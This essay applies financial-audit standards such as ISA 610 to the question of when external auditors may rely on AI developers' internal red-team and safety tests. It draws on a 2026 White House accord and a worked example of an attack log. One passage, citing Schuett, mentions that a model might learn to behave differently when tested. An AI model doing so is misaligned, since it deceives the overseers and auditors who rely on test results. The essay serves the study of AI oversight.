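# When external auditors can rely on an AI developer's internal safety and red-team work

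## External audit, internal audit and AI safety teams

In an external audit, an outside person or firm examines an organisation's claims, or the procedures behind them, and states a conclusion that other people can use. In the familiar case of a company's accounts, managers prepare the financial statements, and an accounting firm examines them and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect what an investor or lender decides. Auditors can examine other claims in the same way. For example, an external auditor might examine an AI developer's claim that its safeguards stop nearly all attempts to misuse a model, and do so for customers, insurers or a government.

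Audit evidence is the information on which the auditor bases its conclusion. In a financial audit it includes invoices, letters from banks confirming balances, counts of goods in a warehouse and answers from staff. The auditor needs enough evidence, and it has to be reliable and relevant to the claim. A thousand genuine sales invoices, for example, cannot show whether the company has left debts out of its accounts. Auditors generally give more weight to evidence they collect themselves than to evidence they get through the company. At an AI developer, the evidence would include logs of attacks on the model, records of which safeguards were switched on at the time, interviews with the people who ran the tests, and the results of the auditor's own attacks.

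Many large organisations also have an internal audit function, a unit that checks their governance, risk management and controls. A control is a procedure that the organisation runs to prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as a second signature on large payments or a safety test before a model's release. Internal auditors find out whether the controls work and whether staff follow them, and they report to managers and the board. They do not run the controls they check. Their work can closely resemble the external auditor's, down to the same test on the same control, but they are employees of the organisation they audit.

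### Why an auditor would use internal work, and the danger in it

Suppose a retailer keeps stock in 60 warehouses, and its internal auditors attended the yearly stock count at 40 of them. The external auditor could send its own people to all 60. It could also read the internal auditors' records, recount the stock at a few of those 40 warehouses, and use the records instead of visiting most of the rest. Accountants call this "using the work of" internal auditors. A shorter name is reliance. The internal work becomes part of the external auditor's evidence, so the external auditor does less testing or different testing.

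The savings could be larger at an AI developer. A red team, meaning people or programs that attack a model to find failures, may have spent months on one model. Its members know the earlier versions, can switch off single safeguards to see what each contributes, and may handle material on weapons that the developer will not give to outsiders. An outside firm that arrives a few weeks before a release has little time to build the same knowledge. Repeating thousands of tests also takes computing power and skilled labour, and if the internal work was good, most of that effort will only confirm what is already in the log.

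If the internal work was poor, though, an external auditor who relies on it brings its faults into the audit. Outsiders want an audit because they cannot check the company's claims about itself, and an internal test result is one of those claims. The people who produced it depend on the company for their pay and promotion. Even if they are honest, they may have picked easier tests or stopped looking for problems as the release date approached. If the external auditor adopts a mistaken result, the public sees it under an independent firm's name and has more reason to believe it.

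### The sequence in ISA 610

Accountants have rules for this trade-off, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) set out in International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 610 (Revised 2013), *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*. The standard is for audits of financial statements, so it doesn't bind anyone who examines an AI developer's safety claims, but it gives a detailed answer to the same problem.

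Under ISA 610, the external auditor has sole responsibility for the audit opinion, and using internal auditors' work does not reduce that responsibility. The IAASB also lets the external auditor decide whether to rely on that work at all, however good the internal function is, so a company that pays for a good one cannot count on a smaller audit bill.

Only some of the help that internal auditors give external auditors amounts to reliance. The external auditor may just ask them where they think errors are likely. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to read the red team's reports, learn which attacks came closest to working, and focus the auditor's own tests on those. The auditor still does all of its own testing. Reliance begins when the auditor uses internal work, in the IAASB's phrase, "in partial substitution for audit evidence" that it would otherwise have obtained directly. The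 standard prescribes a fixed order of steps for reliance.

The auditor starts with the function as a whole, before accepting any single piece of its work, and evaluates it on three criteria:

- objectivity, meaning whether the function's place in the organisation, and the policies around it, let internal auditors reach judgments free of bias, conflicts of interest and pressure;
- competence, meaning whether the function has the knowledge, skill and resources that the work needs;
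- a systematic and disciplined approach, meaning that the function plans, supervises, reviews and documents its work and has quality control over it.

If the function fails any one of these criteria, the external auditor must not use its work, even if it is strong on the others. The IAASB says explicitly that neither competence nor protection from pressure can compensate for a lack of the other. A red team with no protection from the executive who wants the model released would therefore fail, however good its attacks were. Above the minimum, objectivity and competence vary by degree, and that degree affects the auditor's next decision.

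The external auditor decides how much of the internal auditors' work to use, and for what. It first considers whether the work is relevant to its own plan. It must then use less of that work, and do more itself, when the tests require more judgment, the risk of a material misstatement is higher, the internal auditors' objectivity is less well supported, or their competence is lower. For a significant risk, one serious enough to need special attention, the external auditor may use internal work only for procedures that involve limited judgment. The external auditor makes all the significant judgments in the audit, including whether there has been enough testing. It must also consider the plan as a whole, because a series of reductions in its own work can each look reasonable but together leave it doing very little of the audit. It tells the board, or whoever else oversees the company's management,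 how it plans to use the internal work.

Next the auditor tests the work it has chosen. It discusses the plan with the internal function, reads the relevant reports, and examines the body of work as a whole. It checks whether the function properly planned, carried out, supervised, reviewed and documented the work, whether the function had enough evidence for its conclusions, and whether its reports match its results. The auditor can settle some of this by asking questions, watching tests in progress and going through working papers. The IAASB also always requires some reperformance, though not in every area of the work. In reperformance, the external auditor repeats internal tests to see whether the results hold. It may re-examine the same items or, where that is impossible, examine similar items that the internal team did not. Afterwards the auditor checks whether its first judgments about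 the function still stand.

Finally, the auditor documents its evaluation of each of the three criteria, what internal work it used and why, and what it did to check that work.

External auditors evaluate the internal function before relying on a repeated sample of its tests. If the auditors' results match the team's, that can show that the team ran those tests correctly and reported them accurately. It is much weaker evidence about tests the team chose not to run, and a team under pressure may well have left out the tests most likely to embarrass the company. Partly for that reason, a matching sample cannot replace the evaluation or reverse a failure in it, even if a developer proposes that auditors accept the remaining results on the strength of the sample.

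ISA 610 also covers direct assistance, in which internal auditors carry out the external auditor's procedures under its direction, supervision and review. For example, an AI developer's staff might run the auditor's attacks on an unreleased model that the auditor is not allowed to access. Some countries prohibit direct assistance in financial audits. Where the law allows it, the IAASB requires the company to agree in writing not to interfere, and the external auditor must trace some of the results back to the underlying evidence. Internal auditors may not make significant judgments or work on matters that they have already handled and that their function reports to management or the board.

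### The American standard, and audits of other claims

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow standards maintained by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its counterpart to ISA 610 is AS 2605, *Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*. Under both standards, the external auditor alone is responsible for the report and has to test some of the internal work that it uses. They differ mainly in how the auditor comes to use that work, which AS 2605 presents as a question of efficiency. An auditor who decides that considering internal work would be efficient should assess "the competence and objectivity of the internal audit function". *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605*, a set of comments on the standard from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, quotes this passage.

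That passage contains two criteria, while ISA 610 has three. Under AS 2605, the auditor does ask managers and internal auditors which professional standards the function applies, what its audit plan contains, and whether anyone limits its access to records or the scope of its work. But AS 2605 has no separate third test for a disorderly function to fail, as ISA 610 does. A red team of skilled attackers who are well protected from management but keep poor records might therefore satisfy the American criteria, while the international standard would rule its work out.

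The IIA objects that these inquiries leave too much to the external auditor's subjective judgment. It would judge competence and objectivity solely by conformity with its own Global Internal Audit Standards, and would ordinarily expect the internal audit function to have passed the independent external assessment that those standards require at least every five years. The IIA has an interest here, since it writes the standards and issues the professional certificate that it wants the PCAOB to mention. Its complaint is still fair, because interviews with a team and its managers are weak evidence of the team's quality. The same remedy would work for AI red teams only if they had a professional standard of similar standing against which an outsider could assess them.

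A claim about attacks on a model is not a financial statement, so neither ISA 610 nor AS 2605 would govern an audit of it. An accounting firm working under the international standards would follow ISAE 3000 (Revised), the IAASB's general standard for assurance engagements other than audits or reviews of historical financial information. (In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner examines a claim and reports a conclusion on it.) Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who plans to use internal auditors' work evaluates the same three criteria, and also whether the work is adequate for the engagement. Because this requirement is much shorter than ISA 610, ISA 610 remains the better guide to how the evaluation would work in practice. In the United States, the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) serve the same purpose as ISAE 3000. A technical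 evaluator that is not an accounting firm may not be bound by any of these standards unless its contract says otherwise.

### The White House accord

Until recently, few developers had promised to have an outside auditor, so whether one could use a safety team's tests was a largely hypothetical question. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document in which the companies commit to four layers of controls and audits for their most advanced models.

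The first layer is the controls themselves. Companies monitor what their models can do, and how well the models' behaviour matches their developers' intentions, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also make sure that models do not break into technical systems. The second layer is an internal team that checks that these controls are operating as intended and that the company fixes what goes wrong. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the whole system and receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. These layers correspond to line staff, internal audit, external audit and the audit committee in financial auditing. A separate test determines whether a given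 safety team belongs in the first layer or the second.

*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the wording of the layers, and the second and third cover almost the same thing. The internal team is to ensure that controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the external auditor is to carry out "independent assessments" of the same thing. An external auditor will therefore often find that an internal team has already assessed the same controls, but the wording of the two layers leaves open whether the auditor may use that work. A strict reading of "independent assessments" could require the auditor to run every test itself. An accountant would read the phrase to mean that the auditor must judge the evidence and sign the conclusion independently, but may use some evidence from inside the company.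 This second reading is closer to established audit practice, but it is safe only if the auditor also accepts the conditions that come with that practice, none of which appear in the wording.

The accord is voluntary and, Mascellino reported, creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practices, and the text leaves room for later laws. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection would be stronger if external auditors relied on a developer's internal tests, because a developer that set the scope of its audit and supplied most of the tests would influence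 both what the audit examined and what it found.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the accord more narrowly for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may audit, but the gap is real. One of her examples is a firm that judges controls it helped to design. The IAASB warns of a similar problem, in which an accounting firm provides a client's internal audit services and then uses the results in its own external audit. People who review their own firm's work are less likely to doubt it. A company that sells red-teaming to a developer, and later relies on those tests to audit the developer, would have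 the same problem.

In December the companies attached dates to the four layers. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each of the six (SpaceX now appears in the list in place of xAI) is to do the following:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
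| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These commitments are voluntary too, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The timetable is awkward for anyone who hopes to rely on internal tests. A company may hire its external auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The internal team and the auditor have the same deadline, so a team formed in December will have almost no past work to evaluate. The large stock of existing tests will come from earlier safety teams and red teams, some of which also build or run the safeguards. The description of the new team has also changed. To "monitor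 model safety" is closer to operating a control, which is the accord's first layer, than to checking whether other people's controls work.

The list of commitments does not specify an auditor, an audit standard or how much confidence the conclusion should carry. Some proposals grade that confidence in "AI Assurance Levels". The candidates for auditor come from two professions. Accounting and assurance firms have shown interest. EY published advice to directors in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), and Desai described a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, the organisation behind AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. The offering combines that certification with a SOC 2 examination, an established type of report on a service company's controls, and includes new technical tests every quarter.

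Technical evaluators are the other candidates. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published eleven days before the accord. They want every leading developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company on terms that protect their independence. Under those terms, no developer should own or govern an evaluation organisation, have other significant commercial business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. A large accounting firm that also sells advice to AI companies could find it hard to meet the condition on other business. The signatories also want evaluators to be free to report where their conclusions differ from those of company employees. An auditor that relies on internal tests needs the same freedom, because a disagreement between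 its own results and the internal ones is the clearest sign that it should rely less on those tests.

### A running case

In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that fewer than 1% of a defined set of misuse attacks get past its model's safeguards. It has written down which requests count as misuse, which attack techniques belong to the set, and what counts as a successful attack. Its red team has logged 1,000 attacks from the set, and none succeeded. The developer hires an external auditor to state whether the evidence supports the claim, and hands over the log.

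The log is strong evidence that the true success rate is below 1%, provided the 1,000 attacks were independent random draws from the set and were run and scored properly. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no success would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, which is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. But the team may have drawn its attacks from the easier part of the set, or tested a version of the model with stricter safeguards than the one on sale. It may also have tried each attack only once, when a determined attacker would try fifty times, or scored partial successes as failures. In each case the log would still show 1,000 attacks and no success, so the auditor has to decide how many of those results it can use and how many attacks it must run itself.

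## Deciding whether a safety team counts as internal audit

Before deciding how much of the 1,000-attack log to use, the auditor has to decide whether the red team that produced it is part of an internal audit function. ISA 610 applies only to companies that have such a function. If the team is not part of one, the auditor cannot use the team's results in place of its own tests under ISA 610 and has to treat the log as a different kind of evidence.

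### The test in ISA 610

Many people in a company do work that resembles auditing, such as a finance manager who compares the sales ledger with the bank statements every month. Under paragraph 10 of the standard, the IAASB treats such checks as internal controls unless an objective and competent function performs them with a systematic and disciplined approach. The auditor therefore needs evidence of these qualities before treating a team's work as internal audit. The auditor might be able to rely on one team's results but not another's, even if both teams ran the same attacks with the same software.

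Whatever the team is called, the auditor looks at what its people do and whether they meet the conditions in paragraph 10. Under paragraph A2, a unit with a name other than "internal audit" can qualify, so a "red team" might have a good case. An outside firm that does internal audit work under contract can also qualify. A "safety assurance" team that spends half its week adjusting the model's filters would be unlikely to qualify, despite its name.

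Paragraph A3 excludes most of the people who know the safeguards best, because staff with operational or managerial duties outside the internal audit function would ordinarily face serious threats to their objectivity. The IAASB's example is an owner who also manages the business and personally monitors its controls. However careful and motivated the owner is, that monitoring is a control rather than internal audit. The same applies to an engineer who built a filter and now tests it every day. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, but a developer would have to explain why its case is one.

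An auditor can often reject a team quickly, for example, when an organisation chart and two interviews show that the testers also maintain the safeguards. Accepting a team takes much longer because the auditor must first evaluate it on all three of the standard's criteria.

In doubtful cases, the auditor can ask what would happen to the next release if the team disappeared. If the release process would lose a step, the team is operating a control. If every safeguard and check would remain, and the board would only know less about whether they worked, the team's role is closer to internal audit.

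Many companies already divide their staff in roughly this way, under the IIA's Three Lines Model, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains. Staff who make and sell the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance specialists, the second line, support those staff and also monitor and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, is separate from both groups and reports to the board. Most disputes about safety teams will be about whether a team that challenges its colleagues is separate enough from them to count as internal audit. If it is not, its work is still a control, even if it criticizes them harshly.

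Schuett also pointed out that, outside corporate governance, "internal audit" can mean any audit that a company's own people carry out. A developer may use the phrase this way to describe engineers' checks on their own model.

### What the answer changes

Without the log, the auditor would need to run about 300 attacks chosen at random from the developer's set, and all of them would have to fail, to support the claim with 95% confidence. (If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 299 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%.) With the log, the auditor could run fewer attacks, and how many fewer depends on who produced the log. The auditor of a safety claim would apply the standards in the table by analogy.

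| Who ran the 1,000 attacks | Standard | What the auditor does with the results |
|---|---|---|
| An internal audit function | ISA 610 | Evaluates the function, repeats some of the attacks, and may then use the log in place of part of its own testing |
| A team that operates a control | ISA 330 | Tests whether the red-teaming procedure reliably finds failures and gets them fixed |
| An outside expert hired by the developer | ISA 500 | Evaluates the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, learns how the expert worked, and judges whether the results suit the claim |

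If the red team is an internal audit function and passes the later checks, the auditor might run 100 attacks of its own instead of 300. The red team's log would count as evidence about the success rate itself.

If the red team operates a control, the auditor tests the procedure. The auditor might pick several past releases and check that the team attacked each model before the release date, covered the required techniques, and retested after each fix. Interviews alone would not be enough. If the procedure works, the auditor has some reason to expect a low attack success rate and can run somewhat fewer attacks of its own, but it cannot count the team's 1,000 results as its own tests. Under ISA 330, an important item needs direct testing however good the controls are.

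A log with no successful attacks is also weak evidence that red-teaming works as a control, because the safeguards may be strong or the team may be failing to find their weaknesses. The auditor would want to see earlier campaigns in which the red team did break the safeguards. It could also plant a known weakness in a test copy of the model and see whether the team finds it.

ISA 500 covers specialists whose work a company uses to prepare its accounts, such as an actuary who estimates what it owes in pensions. A security firm that the developer paid to measure its attack success rate would be in a similar position. The auditor must always repeat part of internal auditors' work, but does not always have to do so with an expert's. Even so, a developer should not be able to get its results accepted more easily by sending the red-teaming to a contractor, because the auditor's effort has to match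 the importance of the expert's work, and here the 1,000 attacks would be nearly all the evidence for the claim. The contractor may also favor the developer because it wants to be hired again.

### The teams at a frontier developer

A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) may have half a dozen groups that test safety in some way.

**The team that builds the safeguards** trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, writes the filters that screen what users ask, and tests both as it works. These tests are part of making and running the control, so under paragraph A3 the team does not count as internal audit. Auditors are unlikely to disagree about this.

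**The team that evaluates models before release** measures what a new model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. Its results are used in deciding whether to release the model, so this team also operates a control. Who makes that decision varies by developer, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee can reverse the outcome. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions, and the chief executive makes the final judgment on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

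Paragraph 10 better supports the view that an evaluation team has operational duties even if it only measures and leaves the release decision to others. The company cannot make that decision without the measurement, and a team that supplies it for every release works to the release schedule. An auditor could still argue that such a team has no operational duties and could qualify as internal audit. Even a senior role can be hard to classify from public documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was there to make risk decisions or to challenge the people who make them.

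**The red team** is the hardest to classify. Attacking a safeguard to see whether it holds is very close to what an internal auditor does when testing a control. In a common arrangement, though, the red team reports each successful attack to the engineers and attacks again after they repair the safeguard. The team is then part of the process that makes the product safe, so its work is a control. An auditor could accept a red team as an internal audit function, whatever its name, if it chose its targets under its own annual plan, took no part in designing repairs, had a second person review its scoring, and reported to a committee of the board.

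Reasonable auditors will differ most over a red team that runs both independently planned campaigns and release tests. A strict auditor would reject all of its work, because the same people under the same manager produced it. A more flexible one might accept the campaigns and treat the release tests as a control, since the IAASB extends its rules to "relevant activities of other functions" that have the right characteristics (paragraph A2). This split is defensible if nobody in the campaigns attacked a safeguard they had helped to repair. In the running case, the auditor should assume that the red team operates a control until the developer produces evidence that it doesn't.

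**A team that reviews other teams' safety arguments** comes closer to internal audit than any other technical group. For example, it might look for gaps in a written case that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. Schuett gave the example of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to demonstrate how the company's alignment methods could fail. Anthropic has also had internal reviewers examine its risk reports. Such a team does not build what it reviews, but if a model cannot be released without its approval, that approval is a control. An auditor might also doubt that a team counts as internal audit if it reviews only the documents people send it, because an internal audit function would plan its work around the company's main risks. Even if the team qualifies, it may have critiqued someone else's tests and run few of its own, so its work could replace few of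 the auditor's own attacks.

**Outside red-teamers under contract** can fall into any of the three categories in the table. If the head of product hires them to attack every model before release, they operate a control. If the head of internal audit hires them for technical work on an internal audit, they are part of that function under paragraph A2. If managers hire them to produce evidence for the 1% claim, they are the company's expert. The contract and who received the report will usually show which category applies, but auditors may disagree when managers use one set of attacks both to approve a release and to support a public claim. Red-teamers whom the external auditor hires are in none of these categories, because they work for the auditor.

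**The internal audit department**, where there is one, fits the definition by design, but it may not have done any relevant work. ICAEW's *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI*, guidance from the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, tells internal auditors to start with governance and adds that their role "is not to become a technical AI function". A department that followed this advice might have good reports on who owns AI risk and whether managers approved each release, without ever having red-teamed the model.

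The external auditor may therefore be able to rely on the work of the internal audit department, which has run no attacks, but treat the red team's 1,000 attacks only as the product of a control. The internal audit department can help by auditing the red team. It could check how the team drew its attacks from the defined set, rescore a sample, and report to the board on whether the procedure works. The IAASB counts tests of whether controls operate effectively as internal work that an external auditor can use. The external auditor could then rely on some of the department's testing of the red team, but would still need attacks of its own to support the 1% figure.

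### Proposals for a true internal audit function

Schuett's argument for an internal audit function starts with the board's non-executive directors, who work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports to the board how large the risks are, and a head of internal audit, who is independent of senior management, tells the board how far it can trust that report.

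Schuett expected internal auditors to find several weaknesses in the safety tests themselves. Developers may not test for some dangerous capabilities. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. The people who evaluate a model are often the ones who built it, and they may play down a worrying result because they want to release the model. Most tests record only what a model does, so their results would be misleading if the model learned to behave differently when tested. An internal auditor could question how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations of them. Schuett also wanted internal auditors to check whether the company keeps the promises in its safety policy, and to act as a contact for whistleblowers.

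He acknowledged that audits slow people down and can delay a release, and that senior managers can find informal ways to influence a function that is officially independent. He also noted that few people know both AI and internal auditing, and that there was no established method for auditing a frontier developer. He thought the benefits outweighed these drawbacks. He relied largely on experience in other industries, since he found no public information suggesting that any frontier developer had such a function.

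*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses the practical questions Schuett left open. The paper is meant for developers and boards, but each of the four design choices it covers also affects what an external auditor could later use.

The function's scope matters most. Internal auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss what is really happening. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed a known vulnerability. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but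 they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new techniques. For a claim about attack success, only internal work on the model could replace the external auditor's own attacks.

The paper compares staffing internal audit with an in-house team, an outside provider, or a mixture of the two. An in-house team can keep secret material inside the company, but outsiders may doubt its independence. Anyone it recruits from the safety teams needs a waiting period before auditing controls they recently helped to design. An outside provider looks more independent but knows the systems less well, and the company must share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists for technical work. ISA 610 allows this, and it is probably the most realistic way to get skilled red-teamers into an internal audit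 function soon.

How often to audit is harder to settle. Internal auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit of a model's safeguards could be three versions out of date by the time an external auditor read it. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance, reviewing the fastest-moving risks more often, and adding rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or a sudden change. Automated checks could run continuously on the systems around the model, but those checks would also need auditing.

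How much internal auditors can conclude depends on what information they can see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish documents about the company's structure, its written procedures, evidence of how staff really work (such as interviews and incident records), and technical material such as logs, test results and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Internal auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works. Some technical material would be dangerous if it leaked, so Gomez and colleagues recommend secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions rather than refusing access outright. An external auditor should find out what the internal auditors were allowed to see, because a report based only on procedures cannot replace any of the external auditor's own test attacks.

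### The EU code, and which developers have such a function

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, includes something close to this function. Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risks (broadly, the large-scale risks of the most advanced models) into four parts: overseeing how the company manages them, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The assurance goes to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body.

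A larger company can count on having met this part of the commitment if it follows a more detailed model. That model makes someone such as a chief audit executive responsible for assurance, supported by "an internal audit function, or equivalent" and, where appropriate, outside assurance. The executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. This is close to the distinction in ISA 610 between monitoring and internal audit.

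The commitment does not strictly require an internal audit department. The general list of who may hold these responsibilities includes internal assurance providers only "if available", and a company may show another way that its arrangements are suitable. The code is optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin only on August 2, 2026. A developer could satisfy the code with an "equivalent" that an external auditor would have to reject under ISA 610, such as a committee of managers who also approve releases.

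There is little public evidence that AI developers have working internal audit functions. Among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, with 50%. Its policy places AI safety under the company's general governance procedures, "including independent internal audit", but the reviewers could not tell whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow procedure. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promised independent internal audits of compliance with its policy. Anthropic described internal compliance reviews but did not name a function to carry them out. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were among the companies that scored zero.

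Little had changed by June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. The institute found no internal or external audit function in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Its audit entries for Anthropic and OpenAI describe outside reviews: a roughly annual check on whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, and audits of OpenAI's security controls.

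These are studies of documents, and a company may do more than it publishes. Signatories to the EU code may publish only a summary of the framework they prepare under it. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has a corporate internal audit department, as large listed companies generally do. That department could examine AI safety even if no safety framework mentions it. An external auditor should therefore ask for the department's charter, its annual plan and any report on the safeguards in question. The internal teams that developers promised under the White House accord might also qualify as internal audit in time, if the companies staff them with people who do not build, test or approve the models for release.

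## Judging whether the internal team is objective

Once a developer has made a plausible case that its red team works as internal audit, the external auditor has to judge whether the team is objective. The IAASB defines objectivity in paragraph A7 of ISA 610 as the ability to do the work without letting "bias, conflict of interest or undue influence of others" override professional judgment. The auditor examines the testers' position in the company and the policies that apply to them, and considers whether someone in that position could report a bad result without suffering for it. The auditor does not need to find out whether the testers are honest.

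Paragraph A7 lists five factors:

- whom the function reports to and, if it reports to management, whether it also has direct access to the board;
- whether its members have conflicting duties, such as operational work outside internal audit;
- whether the board oversees decisions about the function's employment, such as its pay policy;
- whether managers or the board restrict the function, for example in what it may tell the external auditor;
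- whether its members belong to professional bodies that oblige them to be objective, or work under internal policies that achieve the same thing.

### Reporting to management

The IAASB gives particular weight to the function's place in the organisation. Under paragraph A13, a function that reports to management faces a significant threat to its objectivity, unless other factors on the list together reduce the threat to an acceptable level.

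Managers can influence a team without asking for a false result. Suppose the red team in the running case works under the vice president who has to launch the model. The vice president decides the team's promotions, how many people it can hire and how many weeks it has for testing. Two days before the launch, a tester who wants a good review may choose a familiar attack over a new one that might break the safeguard, or score a borderline answer as a refusal. The log could make the safeguards look better than they are even if most of its 1,000 entries are accurate.

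Direct access to the board helps because it lets the head of the team report a finding without the vice president's consent, and the vice president knows it. If a board committee must also approve the head's pay and dismissal, the vice president cannot easily retaliate. A team that reports to management might pass under paragraph A13 if it has both safeguards, but should fail if it has neither.

A red team can have a conflict of interest even if it reports to the head of safety rather than the head of product. The head of safety is often responsible for the safeguards that the red team attacks, so a successful attack reflects badly on the testers' own boss.

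Skill does not reduce any of these threats, which is why, under paragraph A9, competence cannot make up for weak objectivity. Suppose one technique accounts for 5% of the developer's defined set of attacks and works half the time, while all the others fail. The true success rate is then 2.5%, so 1,000 attacks drawn at random from the set would produce about 25 successes. A skilled team that knows about this technique can leave it out and log 1,000 failures, and an auditor who repeats some of the logged attacks will see them fail again. A less skilled team would not know which technique to avoid, so when a team is under pressure, more skill can make its log more misleading.

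### Questions for a red team

An auditor could use the nine questions below to apply the five factors to a red team. The questions about release dates and the power to delay a release help assess the team's place in the organisation. Those about publication and the treatment of staff who raise concerns help assess restrictions on the team.

| Question | Where to find the answer | Answer that should stop reliance |
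|---|---|---|
| Whom does the head of the team report to, and can the head meet the board alone? | Organisation chart, board committee minutes, interview with the head | The head reports to the executive who wants the release and can reach the board only through that executive |
| Did anyone attack a safeguard they had built or repaired? | Code-change records, compared with the names in the attack log | The safeguard's builders ran or scored many of the attacks |
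| Who hires, dismisses and pays the testers? | Bonus rules, share grants, committee minutes | A tester's bonus or share grant depends on a clean result or an on-time release |
| Did the release date decide when testing stopped? | Original test plan, log timestamps, launch calendar | The team dropped planned attacks to meet the date and left this out of its report |
| Can a bad result delay a release? | Records of past release decisions | An executive who wants the release can keep findings from the people who decide |
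| What may testers tell the external auditor? | Confidentiality agreements, private interviews | Managers screen the files or insist on attending the interviews |
| Who controls what the company publishes about the tests? | Drafts compared with published reports | Executives removed bad results and also withheld them from the board or the auditor |
| What happens to staff who raise concerns? | Complaint records, interviews with current and former staff | Someone lost pay or a job for reporting a finding |
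| What duty protects a tester's judgment? | Professional memberships, code of conduct, signed declarations | Managers may tell testers how to score an attack |

The last column is stricter than ISA 610, because under paragraph A13 a single factor is often not enough to rule out a team's work. But each answer in that column means that someone who gains from the release can shape the results or hide them from the auditor, and strengths elsewhere would not fix that. Milder problems can also rule out a team's work in combination. For example, a team could fail if its members own shares, its head has no way to reach the board and its testing ended on the launch date, even though none of these answers appears in the column.

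Share ownership is hard to judge. AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, so an auditor who rejected every team that owns shares would have few teams to rely on. External auditors are not allowed to own shares in a client, but ISA 610 has no such rule for internal auditors. The auditor should ask how much a tester stands to lose from one bad result. A tester who has $3 million in shares, and expects a postponed release to cut their value by 2%, would expect to lose $60,000 by reporting a failure that postpones it. The temptation to hide a failure is greater shortly before staff can sell, for example ahead of a stock market listing. A developer could reduce it by letting testers sell only on fixed dates well away from any release, and by giving a board committee control of their bonuses.

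The team's power to delay a release also affects its objectivity. If nobody acts on its findings, testers soon learn that difficult attacks are not worth the trouble. But a team that must approve every release is itself operating a control, and once it has approved a model, it has a reason to defend that decision. External auditors can probably rely most on a team that has no veto but whose unedited findings go to a board committee that can stop the release.

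Some of the pressure on a team will not appear in any document, so the auditor should interview testers without their managers or the company's lawyers present. The auditor can ask which attack they most wanted to try but did not. ISA 610 is stricter when internal auditors provide direct assistance. The external auditor must ask them about interests and relationships that may threaten their objectivity, and they must agree in writing to report any such threat. An auditor can ask red-teamers for the same written agreement before relying on their log.

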